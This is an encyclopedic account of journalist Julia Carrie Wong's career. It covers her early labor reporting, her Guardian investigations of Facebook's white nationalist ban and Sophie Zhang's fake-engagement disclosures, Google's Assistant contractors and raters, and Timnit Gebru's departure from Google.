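# Julia Carrie Wong: career and technology reporting

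## From San Francisco freelancer to Guardian features writer

Julia Carrie Wong is an American journalist at the Guardian, a British newspaper with a large US edition. She covered technology companies from San Francisco for about five years and is best known for that work. In 2019 she documented white nationalist groups operating openly on Facebook. She later published the account of Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist who had found politicians benefiting from fake engagement, meaning likes, comments or followers from accounts that misrepresent who runs them. She also wrote about the contractors behind Google Assistant and the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a researcher in AI ethics, which studies the harms AI systems cause, such as bias, and who is responsible for them. Much of this reporting relies on people who worked inside the companies and could describe decisions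 that had not been made public.

Wong holds a bachelor's degree in English from Harvard University and a master of fine arts in writing from the University of Iowa, according to Roush (2021) in *Guardian reporter Wong leaves tech beat*, published on a website that tracks business journalists. She came to technology reporting through labor disputes and rents, as her earliest articles show.

### Freelance work in San Francisco

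Wong began freelancing as a reporter in 2014, when people in San Francisco were arguing about the technology boom's effects on the city. Her outlets included Salon, In These Times, the New Yorker, USA Today and Vice, according to Talking Biz News, and she also blogged for The Nation, a progressive magazine. Her work for In These Times, a left-wing magazine with a strong interest in unions, shows most clearly what she cared about. Seven of the ten articles on her author page there are labelled "Labor". They cover farmworkers in the California drought, retail workers in San Francisco, protests against Walmart and a supermarket chain whose staff had wanted their old boss back. Only two of the ten are plainly about technology companies.

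One of those two is Truthout's *San Francisco Protesters Take Aim at Twitter's Tax Breaks* (4 March 2014). More than 400 city employees, many in Cupid costumes, had marched to Twitter's headquarters and left a Valentine asking the company to end its tax breaks. They belonged to Local 1021 of the Service Employees International Union, which was then negotiating contracts for more than 13,000 city workers.

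The grievance went back to 2011, when Twitter was threatening to leave San Francisco for the suburbs to avoid the city's payroll tax. The city responded with a six-year exclusion from the tax for the area around Twitter's offices. Other technology firms moved in, but Twitter remained by far the largest beneficiary. Wong cited a San Francisco Chronicle analysis that put the city's loss on Twitter alone at $56 million over the six years, compared with the city's original estimate of $22 million.

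The union connected this to the city budget. San Francisco was projecting a $69 million deficit for the year, and the union claimed that the gap would disappear if the city stopped making "sweetheart deals" with technology companies. Twitter's tax break alone would not account for the gap, since $56 million over six years is a little over $9 million a year, or about 14% of the deficit. Union officials gave a higher figure for all the companies in the area combined, possibly tens of millions of dollars that year. Wong added a $6 million tax break for Zynga, a games company, and $500 million in fines that the city had chosen not to levy on companies whose private shuttles illegally used public bus stops. The fines are by far the largest item, but they aren't a tax break. Wong reported Twitter's threat to leave, but she did not ask how much payroll tax San Francisco would have collected if the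 company had moved to the suburbs, which heavily affects any estimate of the "loss".

She did take the union's case to the city. Susan Gard, a spokesperson for the human resources department, replied that the tax breaks would not affect the negotiations. Gard said the city's finances had improved, partly because of earlier union concessions, and that the city now wanted simpler work rules, not economic concessions. Karen Joubert, a union officer who had worked for the city for 17 years, didn't believe it. Members had already accepted furloughs, wage freezes and higher pension contributions, and Joubert expected the city to target family health coverage next. Twitter did not respond to requests for comment. Still, almost everyone quoted at length is a union official, so the reader sees the dispute mainly from the union's side.

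The article's most interesting argument comes from Mike Casey, president of the hotel and restaurant workers' union in San Francisco, who had been warning that high rents were damaging the unions' ability to protest. A worker who has to travel an hour and a half to get home can't come back into the city for a demonstration. If Casey was right, displacement did political as well as personal harm, because the boom was pushing out the people best organized to bargain over its terms. Local 1021 was considering responses that were unusual for a public sector union. It planned to support a tax on buying homes for quick resale and was preparing a legal challenge to the deal that let company shuttles use public bus stops for $1 a stop. Its officials were also discussing whether to invest the local's reserves in community land trusts, which hold land to keep the housing on it affordable.

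In late February 2014, Wong was the guest on *Belabored*, Dissent magazine's labor podcast, for an episode on Google and gentrification. That October, the New Yorker published her article on Dropbox, Airbnb and the fight over San Francisco's public spaces.

Her other technology story for In These Times is closer to her later work on AI. *Guards Need Job Security of Their Own, Say Apple Store Protesters*, published in the late summer of 2014, describes a sit-in by twelve union activists at an Apple Store in San Francisco. They were protesting against Apple's use of Security Industry Specialists, a non-union subcontractor that supplied guards for its stores and its Northern California headquarters. The activists carried signs reading "Invisible No More" on a day when Apple was promoting a product launch.

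Wong also photographed the protest, and one of her pictures illustrates Cult of Mac's *Apple's own security guards stage protest outside San Francisco Apple Store*. According to the article, around 50 people took part, the sit-in lasted nearly an hour, and customers had to use a side door. The headline is wrong to call the guards Apple's own, since the union was complaining that they were not Apple employees. A company that hires workers through an agency can set their working conditions indirectly, and the public will often assume that these workers are its employees. Wong wrote about the same arrangement again five years later at Google, where the contractors were language specialists working on a voice assistant.

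In March and April 2014, she wrote blog posts for The Nation on other subjects. One criticized media coverage of San Francisco's gentrification battles. Another asked whether The Intercept, then a new investigative website, could do anything about how white and male policy reporting was. A third was about Suey Park, an Asian American activist whose social media following was exasperating the mainstream press, and a fourth covered Manjula Martin's efforts to tell freelance writers what publications actually pay. The Park post is probably the closest her early work comes to her later writing about race and online hostility, though it isn't very close. The contractor stories have a clear precedent in her 2014 work, but she seems to have taken up organized extremism on the platforms only after she had a job covering technology.

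### SF Weekly and the Guardian

Wong's first staff job was at SF Weekly, a free alternative weekly newspaper, where she covered news and politics. She can't have been there long. She reviewed *Fresh Off the Boat*, a sitcom that ABC first broadcast in February 2015, for In These Times, and her author page there still lists her as a freelancer. She had moved to the Guardian by the middle of 2016 at the latest.

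The Guardian was then building an office in San Francisco. Katharine Viner, its editor-in-chief, had appointed Merope Mills as west coast editor to assemble a team that would start with technology, entertainment and news, InPublishing reported. One reason was that reporters in California could cover the hours between the end of the day in New York and the start of the day in Sydney. Paul Lewis, an investigative reporter, became bureau chief.

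The paper hired Wong together with two other technology reporters, in an announcement reprinted in Adweek's *Guardian US Boosts Tech Reporter Ranks*. Nellie Bowles had covered the industry for Re/code and the San Francisco Chronicle, and was writing for The California Sunday Magazine. Danny Yadron was a cybersecurity reporter at the Wall Street Journal who had earlier covered technology policy in Washington. Technology was already their beat, while Wong came from covering city politics. The announcement lists politics first when it describes her freelance articles on "San Francisco Bay Area politics and the tech industry", which seems accurate.

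Accounts disagree about when Wong joined the Guardian. Roush gives 2015, while others give 2016. The surviving copies of the announcement are undated, but it names Mills as west coast editor, and Viner, who appointed Mills, became editor-in-chief only in June 2015. Roush (2016) reported on 2 June 2016 that Bowles had left the Guardian for Vice. Wong was therefore hired between June 2015 and the start of June 2016, probably not at the very end of that period, since Bowles must have spent some time at the paper before leaving.

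Wong was still at SF Weekly when the Guardian announced that it had hired her specifically to report on technology. The announcement may have come out late in 2015 and Wong may have started work early in 2016, which would explain the two years. There is slight evidence for this. Talking Biz News, where Roush was writing in 2021, had run the hiring announcement, and Roush's later item repeats its sentence about her freelance work almost word for word. The year 2015 may well be the date of that older post. This is a guess, though, and the difference matters little to an account of her career.

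### The technology beat and after

At the Guardian, Wong continued to write about service workers at technology companies, as she had with the guards at Apple. In July 2017 she wrote about the wages of cafeteria workers at Facebook, one of whom was living in a garage near the company's headquarters.

But covering Facebook also led Wong to other subjects. In May 2017 she and Nick Hopkins wrote an article asking whether the site had become a forum for misogyny and racism, part of the Guardian's reporting on how Facebook moderated users' posts. In July 2020 she made a podcast episode about the hate campaign that followed her white nationalism investigation with Anushka Asthana, then the presenter of the Guardian's daily news podcast. Wong told Asthana that covering technology had come to include "this intersection of extremism and hate", according to Talking Biz News' *How a tech reporter was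 threatened after a Facebook story*.

Wong gave up the beat in April 2021. She wrote on Twitter that she looked forward to reporting on "*other things*" and thanked the Guardian for "letting" her change subjects. Roush reported the change on 28 April as a switch to other topics at the same newspaper.

She gives no reason for the move in her statement and doesn't mention the harassment, though it may have played a part. Her use of "letting" suggests that the move was her own idea, since people don't usually thank an employer for letting them do something they never asked for. The emphasis on "other things" suggests she was tired of covering one subject, but any reporter might feel that way after five years on a beat.

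After changing subjects, Wong stayed at the Guardian and still did some reporting on technology companies. On 7 July 2021, ten weeks after the announcement, the Guardian published her article on calls for a US investigation into deceptive Facebook ads tied to a right-wing group. A week later she explained critical race theory on a Harvard Business Review podcast, where she was introduced as the Guardian's Julia Carrie Wong.

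Four years later, Wong was still at The Guardian. On 8 May 2025, The Nation's *The Roots of Elon Musk's War on Empathy* called her "a features writer at The Guardian", a job that generally involves longer articles and no fixed beat. The description accompanied an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* in which the technology critic Paris Marx interviewed her about Musk's opposition to empathy, its origins in the Christian right and its relation to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

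## Two investigations of Facebook

Wong's two best-known investigations of Facebook came out in November 2019 and April 2021. For the first, she checked from outside the company whether it was enforcing a new rule. For the second, she had a source who had worked there for nearly three years and had kept documents.

### White nationalists and the 2019 ban

On 27 March 2019, twelve days after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook announced a ban on praise and support for white nationalism and white separatism. White nationalists want a country run by and for white people, and white separatists want to live apart from everyone else. Facebook said it had banned only white supremacy until then because it had been thinking about nationalism in a broader sense (Reints, 2019, *Facebook Announces Ban on Posts Praising 'White Nationalism' and 'White Separatism'*). It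 now accepted that these ideas were "deeply linked to organized hate groups" (announcement reprinted in Price, 2019, *Facebook Announces a Ban on Praise, Support and Representation of White Nationalism*). Enforcement would start the following week.

Wong's article appeared on 21 November, almost eight months later. The Guardian had identified white nationalist organizations that were still posting on Facebook and then asked Heidi Beirich to review the findings. Beirich directed the Intelligence Project at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization that tracks hate groups. According to AlterNet's *White nationalist groups are still on Facebook despite ban* (2019), the organizations included Red Ice TV, VDare, American Free Press and the Affirmative Right, a rebranding of a blog by the white nationalist Richard Spencer. Two more were Holocaust denial groups, the Institute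 for Historical Review and the Committee for Open Debate on the Holocaust. Beirich said all of them were white nationalist groups and Facebook had no excuse for leaving their material up.

A Facebook spokesperson replied that the company was investigating whether any of the groups broke its rules on organized hate, and would permanently ban any that did. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone at Facebook had looked at them before the Guardian asked. Facebook did not ban Holocaust denial, but the spokesperson said it limited the distribution of such posts and kept the groups out of its recommendations, and was already applying those limits to the two Holocaust denial groups. Wong and Facebook mostly agreed about what was happening with these two groups but disagreed about how to classify them. Facebook treated them as Holocaust deniers, while Beirich counted them as white nationalists,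 whom Facebook's rules did not allow.

Red Ice TV presented itself as a news organization, but Joan Donovan, who studied media manipulation at Harvard, thought it was mainly a political one. Donovan told the Guardian that the Ku Klux Klan had published newspapers too, and that this didn't make their contents news. Wong also noted that Facebook had included Breitbart, a right-wing site that doesn't call itself white nationalist, in its new Facebook News section.

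The six named groups show that the ban had gaps, but not how much white nationalist material Facebook had removed. For its *Facebook White Supremacy Report*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, later searched Facebook for 221 white supremacist groups from lists kept by the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Anti-Defamation League. Facebook's policy was to redirect people who searched for such groups to Life After Hate, an organization that promotes tolerance, but it did so in only 14 of the 221 searches, or about 6%. Facebook could dispute individual entries on the lists, but the project also found groups that the company itself had banned by name. One of them, "Right Wing Death Squad", had at least three Pages, all created before the ban.

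### The harassment of Wong

In March 2021 Margaret Sullivan, then the Washington Post's media columnist, interviewed Wong about the abuse she had received. Sullivan wrote in *Comment: Online harassment of women reporters chillingly real* that the abuse began several years earlier, when Wong wrote on Twitter in support of a journalist whom a white nationalist site had targeted. Wong had described herself in an article as half Chinese American and half Jewish, and her attackers used slurs against both groups. They passed around photographs doctored to give her horns and discussed where she lived.

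It got worse in 2019, after Wong wrote about the man accused of killing 23 people at a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, who had allegedly posted a manifesto on the anonymous message board 8chan. Users of 8chan and other sites sent her death and rape threats and targeted her family. She worried they would make false complaints to her siblings' employers. Her panic attacks became so severe that she had to take time off work. The Guardian helped with digital security and decided it could treat the damage to her mental health as a workplace injury. Even so, Wong told Sullivan she was embarrassed that she couldn't do her job. She also pointed out that freelancers, as she had once been, often have no employer to protect them.

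It is unclear how much of the harassment was a response to the Facebook investigation. The Guardian's podcast connected the hate campaign with that article, but Sullivan does not mention it. The El Paso shooting was in August 2019, three months before the Facebook article appeared, and the first abuse came years before both. Most likely, this was one long campaign that intensified whenever Wong wrote about the far right, and the Facebook article added to it.

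### Fake engagement in Honduras and Azerbaijan

Sophie Zhang, the source for Wong's second investigation, worked for more than two and a half years on the Facebook team that dealt with fake engagement. Her job was mostly about spam. Zhang (2021) explained in *I saw millions compromise their Facebook accounts to fuel fake engagement*, an essay for the magazine Rest of World, that she did her work on elections in her spare time.

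About six months after she started, in 2018, Zhang noticed that Juan Orlando Hernández, the president of Honduras, was getting large numbers of fake likes on his posts. Fake likes usually come from fake user accounts or from real accounts that someone else has taken over, but many of Hernández's came from Facebook Pages, which are public profiles meant for businesses, organizations and public figures.

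The method worked because Facebook limits how many personal profiles one user can run but set no comparable limit on Pages, as Global Voices explained in *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes—for years* (2021). Pages can like, share and comment just as profiles can. An operator could open a single account, create hundreds of Pages and give each one a person's name, a photograph and perhaps a job title. The operator then used the Pages to like the president's posts and leave friendly comments. To other users, the Pages looked like a crowd of Hondurans who approved of their president.

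The trick was hard to catch because the operator's own account could be genuine. Facebook had teams looking for fake profiles, but fake Pages did not get the same attention, according to Community Signal, a podcast about managing online communities that drew on Wong's reporting. The podcast reported that 59,100 users liked Hernández's posts during one six-week period in 2018 and that more than 78% of the likes were fake, which would leave about 13,000 real supporters.

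Facebook confirmed much of this in July 2019, when Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, announced that the company had removed 181 accounts and 1,488 Pages in Honduras. Gleicher (2019) wrote in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Thailand, Russia, Ukraine and Honduras* that the operators had made Pages look like user profiles, and that some of the activity led back to people who managed social media for the Honduran government. The removed accounts and Pages are far too few to explain some 46,000 fake likers, so the president was probably also getting fake likes from ordinary fake or hijacked accounts.

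In Azerbaijan, supporters of the ruling party used the same kind of Page mainly to attack opposition figures and independent news outlets, leaving hostile comments on their Pages along with praise for the government. Katy Pearce, who studies social media in Azerbaijan at the University of Washington, told BuzzFeed News that authoritarian governments humiliate their opponents so that the public won't see them as a credible alternative. Ordinary people also learn to keep quiet if posting an opinion brings hundreds of insults.

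Zhang wrote that the commenters were employees who worked from nine to six, Monday to Friday. Facebook's analysis supports this. In a statement carried by Public Radio of Armenia, the company said the comments seemed to come in regular shifts during Azerbaijani working hours. In October 2020 it removed 589 Facebook accounts, 7,665 Pages and 437 Instagram accounts, which it linked to the ruling party's youth union. Facebook's *October 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) covers 14 networks, and the Azerbaijani one accounts for 96% of the Pages removed that month. Most of the other networks had fewer than 50 Pages each.

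### What Zhang said happened inside Facebook

Zhang reported the Honduran network to Facebook's threat intelligence team, which investigates coordinated deception, and to its policy reviewers. Both took months to act. She wrote that local policy staff confirmed the president's marketing team had openly admitted to organizing the activity, yet removing it still took almost a year. The operators were back within two weeks. By her account, Facebook began to investigate the problem in Azerbaijan only a year after she first reported it.

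Zhang blamed a shortage of resources and the company's fear of bad press, and rejected the idea that Facebook's staff were malicious. Facebook gave priority to the United States and Western Europe. At a company summit in 2020, she wrote, someone told her that anything published in the New York Times or the Washington Post would get higher priority. A leader in her organization also told her that her political work could not be having much impact, because the press would have noticed serious problems. This reasoning disadvantaged Honduras and Azerbaijan, where few American reporters were looking. Zhang found that complaining on the internal message board got better results than using the official channels. Eventually, she said, managers ordered her to stop the political work or lose her job.

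Zhang also later told Popovich (2021), in *I tried doing everything I could within the system*, that Facebook had a conflict of interest, because the people who decided what to take down were also responsible for good relations with important people. In Honduras and Azerbaijan, the rule-breakers were on the same side as the important people.

Facebook disputed Zhang's account of its priorities. Liz Bourgeois, a spokesperson, told BuzzFeed News in September 2020 that specialized teams worked on such deception full time and had removed more than 100 networks. By May 2021 Facebook had removed more than 150, about half of them domestic networks in Latin America, the Middle East, North Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, and the company said that it "fundamentally" disagreed with Zhang. The regional figure is a fair answer to any claim that Facebook ignored the rest of the world, but it does not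 address the charge of delay, since Facebook did not say in either reply when it had first learned of the two networks. The evidence for the dates and the conversations with managers is mainly Zhang's word, though her claims about the networks themselves held up well.

### From the memo to the Guardian series

Wong and Zhang had met a few years before the series and were in touch while Zhang still worked at Facebook. Zhang planned to leave after the US election of November 2020, and Wong agreed to wait, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *A tale of two Facebook leaks* (2021). Facebook fired Zhang first, citing poor performance and telling her that she had spent more time on her investigations than on her formal duties. Columbia Journalism Review dates the firing to August 2020, but Zhang and BuzzFeed News date it to September, which is more likely right.

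Zhang turned down a $64,000 severance package because it required her to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. She offered to stay through the election as an unpaid volunteer, but Facebook refused. She posted a farewell memo of nearly 8,000 words on the company's internal message board. Facebook removed it within hours and restored it the following week after employees protested. She had also put a copy on her own website, which the hosting company took down after Facebook complained.

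BuzzFeed News obtained a shorter version of the memo and published excerpts that September. Zhang declined to talk to its reporters and objected to publication, partly because she feared disrupting Facebook's preparations for the election. She decided to come forward only after the memo and the leak had failed to produce the changes she wanted. "When everything else had failed, I called Julia," she told Columbia Journalism Review. Zhang gave documents and interviews to Wong, who did the reporting.

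The series began in the week before 18 April 2021, shortly before Wong left the technology beat. Columbia Journalism Review counts five articles based on Zhang's evidence. They cover Honduras, Azerbaijan, a network of fake accounts run by an Indian member of parliament, an American political consultancy that deceived voters, and Facebook's habit of putting the West first. Wong wrote about deceptive political ads again that July.

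Much of this was already public. Facebook had announced the Honduran takedown in 2019 and the Azerbaijani one in October 2020. BuzzFeed News had reported the delays, the return of the Honduran network and Zhang's complaint about priorities. It had also reported that an administrator of Hernández's official Page had been running hundreds of the fakes.

Wong's biggest contribution was Zhang's account under her own name, with documents that readers could weigh against Facebook's denials. Wong also explained the mechanism much more clearly. BuzzFeed News had written mostly about "fake accounts", which suggests invented people, while the Guardian explained how Pages let one person pose as hundreds. The Guardian's account of the Indian case was also more specific. In the excerpts published earlier, Zhang had described a network of more than a thousand actors trying to influence the Delhi elections,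 but had not tied it to a member of parliament. Wong's investigation covered 25 countries, according to Global Voices, which made the failures in Honduras and Azerbaijan look less isolated.

Facebook's takedown in October 2020 did not end the abuse in Azerbaijan. On 24 March 2021, a few weeks before the series, the news outlet Mikroskop Media posted a graphic about Covid vaccinations that drew more than 1,600 comments, most of them from fake Pages. The founder of Azerbaijan Internet Watch, whom the Guardian had interviewed for its series, reported this in Global Voices.

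Karen Hao's profile of Zhang followed in MIT Technology Review on 29 July 2021. Hao focused more on Zhang's life and why she stayed at Facebook as long as she did. Finding election interference had not been Zhang's job, and in a passage quoted by Werdmuller (2021), Hao concluded that it was "pure luck" that the public knew so much about such interference on Facebook.

### Zhang and Frances Haugen

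Frances Haugen, another former Facebook employee, became far better known than Zhang that autumn. She had leaked internal documents to Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal, which published eleven articles, and she revealed her identity on the television program *60 Minutes* on 3 October 2021. Two days later she testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Zhang had received no invitation to do so in the six months since the Guardian series. When broadcasters began to interview Zhang, they often presented her as an addition to Haugen's story. Wong objected on Twitter that it was "weird to retcon her into a secondary player". "Retcon" is a fans' word for rewriting an old plot to fit a new one. The Conversationalist (2021) quoted the tweet in an essay on the two women.

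Wong's first explanation was publicity. Haugen had a former Obama aide as her publicist and lawyers from a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, and she later shared her documents with a group of 18 news outlets. Zhang, a self-described introvert, did everything herself and told Columbia Journalism Review that she had "zero PR preparation". An essay in The Conversationalist puts more weight on identity, arguing that journalists and politicians found it easier to accept Haugen, who is white, than Zhang, a trans woman whose parents emigrated from China.

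The subject probably mattered as well. Early coverage of Haugen's documents concentrated on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, which senators from both parties could be angry about. Wong pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had also used the documents for an article on human trafficking and violence around the world, but that this article didn't lead to a congressional hearing. The comparison is a good one because the whistleblower and the publicity team were the same and only the subject differed. Wong concluded that American journalists, politicians and the public shared Facebook's preference for problems in rich, English-speaking countries. Another, less damning explanation is that BuzzFeed News had published the main part of Zhang's story seven months before the Guardian did, so some editors may have considered it old news.

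Zhang testified before the British Parliament in October 2021, and in June 2022 the Independent reported her complaint that she was being blocked from testifying before India's, according to headlines collected in Better World Info's *Sophie Zhang (USA 2021)*.

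## Google's AI workers: the Assistant contractors and Timnit Gebru

In May 2019 Wong published an article about the linguists who made language data for Google Assistant, the voice assistant that responds to "OK Google" on phones and speakers. Most of them worked for outside agencies, as did the Apple security guards in her early labor reporting. A year and a half later she covered the dispute over the exit of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research team on AI ethics.

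### What the Pygmalion linguists made

Google began the project, code-named Pygmalion, in 2014 to improve its speech recognition, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. A voice assistant has to recognize many phrasings of the same request. Someone who wants a reminder may say "remind me in five minutes" or put the time first. The linguists wrote out such variations by hand, along with grammars that let the software respond correctly, according to *The army of contractor-linguists who power Google Assistant*, Boing Boing's summary of Wong's article.

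They also labelled text for neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples. In 2016 Google was training these networks to shorten a long web passage to the few words that answered a question, for both its search results and Assistant. Old news stories provided ready-made examples, since a headline is a short summary of the article below it. David Orr, a Google product manager, called these "silver" data, useful because there was so much of it. The "gold" data came from Pygmalion, whose linguists shortened sentences themselves and marked the parts of speech. Few people can do this kind of labelling, unlike tagging photographs of cats, which the public will do for free. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Machine Learning Sentence Compression Algorithms Powers Features Snippets* (2016) quotes a Wired article that put the team at about 100 linguists with PhDs.

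By 2019 the Pygmalion team had 40 to 50 Google employees and about 200 agency workers, according to Fox News's summary of the Guardian's report. The agency workers all had at least a bachelor's degree, and some had doctorates.

### Unpaid overtime and the hope of a permanent job

Wong's sources alleged that contractors regularly worked more than 40 hours a week but received pay for only 40. A former associate linguist told her that the contractors knew never to put more than 40 hours on a timesheet, but that nobody told them to stop working at that point. The work often took more than eight hours a day. One person who recorded overtime was told off but not punished. If this is right, supervisors could get unpaid work without ordering it, by assigning too much work and discouraging people from recording the time.

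Contractors put up with it because they hoped Google would hire them. Google's median salary was over $240,000, far more than contractors earned. One contractor said the agency job had come with an explicit warning that it led nowhere, yet everyone could see that some associate linguists became project managers and some project managers became Google employees. The head of the team in 2019 had once been a contractor. According to one former temp who became a Google employee, the executive who founded the team told outsourced project managers at a London meeting in April 2017 that the position "was designed for conversion" and that they should ask for more work.

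Google's reply was mostly about its policy. Eileen Naughton, its vice president of people operations, said that all temporary workers must be paid for overtime, and that Google would compensate anyone who had not been and act against employees who broke the rule. A person at the company told Fox News that contract work was not a trial run for a permanent job and that Google trained supervisors to say so. Wong's sources knew that company policy barred supervisors from holding out the prospect of permanent jobs, and were complaining that supervisors did it anyway. The real promotions probably mattered more than anything supervisors said, because seeing colleagues get hired gave contractors a reason to work late even if nobody had promised them anything.

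Google had learned of a possible violation in February 2019 and was still investigating when the story came out. Google and Adecco, one of the agencies, asked contractors to submit their unpaid hours. One of Wong's sources could not claim because they had never kept track of those hours. Supervisors may not have wanted to see the hours on a timesheet, which would help explain the missing records.

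The evidence is mostly anonymous testimony, but the New York Times reported similar accounts. Five people familiar with Pygmalion described the project to its reporter. One full-time employee had complained to human resources that project leaders pressed contractors to work extra hours without reporting them, and two employees described subtle promises of permanent jobs. Some of these people may also have talked to Wong, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. The complaint to human resources is stronger evidence because someone with no overtime of their own to claim had raised the matter inside Google.

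### Why Google kept contractors at a distance

Pygmalion's contractors were a small part of Google's workforce. In March 2019 the company had about 121,000 temps and contractors and 102,000 full-time employees. Shoot (2018) noted in *How Does Google Treat Its Temp Workers?* that the Guardian had reported in December 2018 on an internal training document about how employees should treat these workers. Contractors on the Pygmalion team could ride the company bus but couldn't use its wifi. Their contracts also forbade them to list Google as their employer on a résumé, where they had to write "Google by Adecco" instead.

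There is a legal reason for some of what looks like pettiness here. In the United States, a company that controls a worker's hours and conditions, or can fire the worker, may count as an employer even if an agency pays the wages. *Temps in Tech*, by the advocacy group National Employment Law Project, quotes internal Google documents that call joint-employer status potentially "exceedingly costly for Google in terms of benefits". OnContracting, a site that helps people find contract jobs, estimated that a technology company saves an average of $100,000 a year on each American job it gives to a contractor. Google said that saving money was not its only reason for using contractors.

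In April 2019, the month before Wong's article, Google announced that staffing agencies would have to provide health care, paid parental leave and at least $15 an hour. Contractors had written an open letter asking for equal pay, and hundreds of Google employees had protested when about 80% of a 43-person contract team working on Assistant lost their jobs.

Google was also putting more distance between contractors and full-time staff. Three workers told the New York Times that many contractors who had reported to a Google employee now reported to another contractor, the only one allowed to speak to full-time staff. Google was moving some groups into separate buildings. These changes would make it harder for a Google supervisor to extract unpaid overtime, but also for a contractor to impress anyone who could offer a permanent job.

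### From linguists to chatbot raters

The 2019 benefits did not reach everyone. Google also depends on "quality raters", who check that search results and advertisements are relevant and free of scams. There were at least 10,000 worldwide in March 2023, when NPR reported on their campaign for better conditions. Those at Appen, an Australian company, earned $14 to $14.50 an hour and could work no more than 29 hours a week. Google's benefits standard applied only to people who spent at least 30 hours a week on its work and had access to its corporate systems or campuses. Teresa Partain, a rater, told NPR that 30 hours a week "is what we can't go past."

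In February 2023, raters took a petition to Google's headquarters asking Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of search and advertising, to meet them about pay and benefits. The petition had more than 850 signatures when NPR reported on it. Google replied that its suppliers set the terms of employment. Appen had raised wages from roughly $10 to $13 in January, after the Alphabet Workers Union, which organizes workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, published an open letter. After the rally, Appen promised a further raise to $15. The union's campaign is a much more likely cause of these raises than a four-year-old article about a different team.

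Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* summarized a Bloomberg report on workers at Appen and Accenture who were paid as little as $14 an hour to review answers from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

By 2025 some of these workers were close successors to the Pygmalion linguists. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), an article in The Nation, described about 1,400 raters at GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary. They graded and rewrote answers from Google's AI products, including Gemini, and drafted instructions for training them. Generalists started at $16 an hour. "Super raters", who usually had master's degrees or doctorates, earned $20 or more for the same kind of work, and those hired through another layer of agencies earned about two-thirds as much as their colleagues.

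Pygmalion's contractors had hoped to join Google, while GlobalLogic's were trying to form a union. On 21 January 2025, Ricardo Levario, a former teacher, and other union members used the company's social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later, GlobalLogic banned the use of those channels during working hours. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on a Monday morning, and by 1 p.m. Levario had lost his job. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that another worker, Faith Frontera, missed the channels because they had helped remote staff "to feel less robotic and more human".

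The timing and a recording both support the claim of retaliation. In the recording, a manager told staff that pay and days off were not appropriate subjects to share with everyone. American labor law generally protects such conversations if an employer allows other talk unrelated to work. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer, so its reasons for the firing are missing from the account.

Google told The Nation that the raters were "employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet". The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the right to organize, had ruled in January 2025 that Google was the joint employer of a different group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision in April. If Google is not their joint employer, the raters would probably have to bargain with each contracting company separately, and Google could respond to a successful union by ending the contract.

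### The paper Google did not want its name on

Pygmalion's linguists prepared examples by hand. Large language models, which were becoming more important to Google by 2020, instead learn by predicting words in enormous collections of unlabeled text, mostly from the web. BERT, which Google built and used in search, had learned from 3.3 billion words, and GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in June 2020, had learned from almost half a trillion. Fortune (2020) noted that such models also helped to create digital assistants.

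Gebru had long worried about what was in collections like these. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini had shown that commercial software for detecting a person's gender was nearly perfect on white men and very inaccurate on Black women, probably because of the photographs used to train it. In September 2020 she asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to work with her on the ethical problems of language models. They wrote a paper with a graduate student and four of Gebru's colleagues at Google, including Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with her.

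*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed existing research and contained no new experiments. It began with energy use, citing an estimate that training one language system had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That figure included an automated search through many possible designs, which uses an unusually large amount of energy. A single training run of a basic version of BERT took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The researchers also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or Sudan to suffer the effects of climate change for the sake of models that mostly served English speakers.

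Their argument about data doesn't depend on these estimates. A bigger collection of web text isn't necessarily more representative, because young people and people in rich countries write more of the web, and the methods of gathering and filtering text narrow it further. A model trained on this text can pick up racist and sexist associations. If the collection is too large to document, its makers can't find out what the model has learned from. Bender and colleagues therefore recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could document, and budget for the documentation from the start.

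"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that language models manipulate the form of language without understanding it, and that people are easily misled into seeing meaning in the output. A "stochastic parrot" is a program that repeats language using statistics. The claim about understanding is hard to reconcile with what language models can do now, but Google did not name it among the paper's faults.

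### Fired or resigned

In late November 2020, Google executive Megan Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru's manager could read her a list of objections but was not allowed to give her a copy, according to Simonite's (2021) Wired investigation, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru wrote a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

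On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to make sure her team was stable. The other went to an internal list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI lab, and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* printed it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because there was "zero accountability", and suggested looking for ways to put outside pressure on Google's leaders.

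Kacholia replied the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions and that the end of Gebru's employment "should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign".

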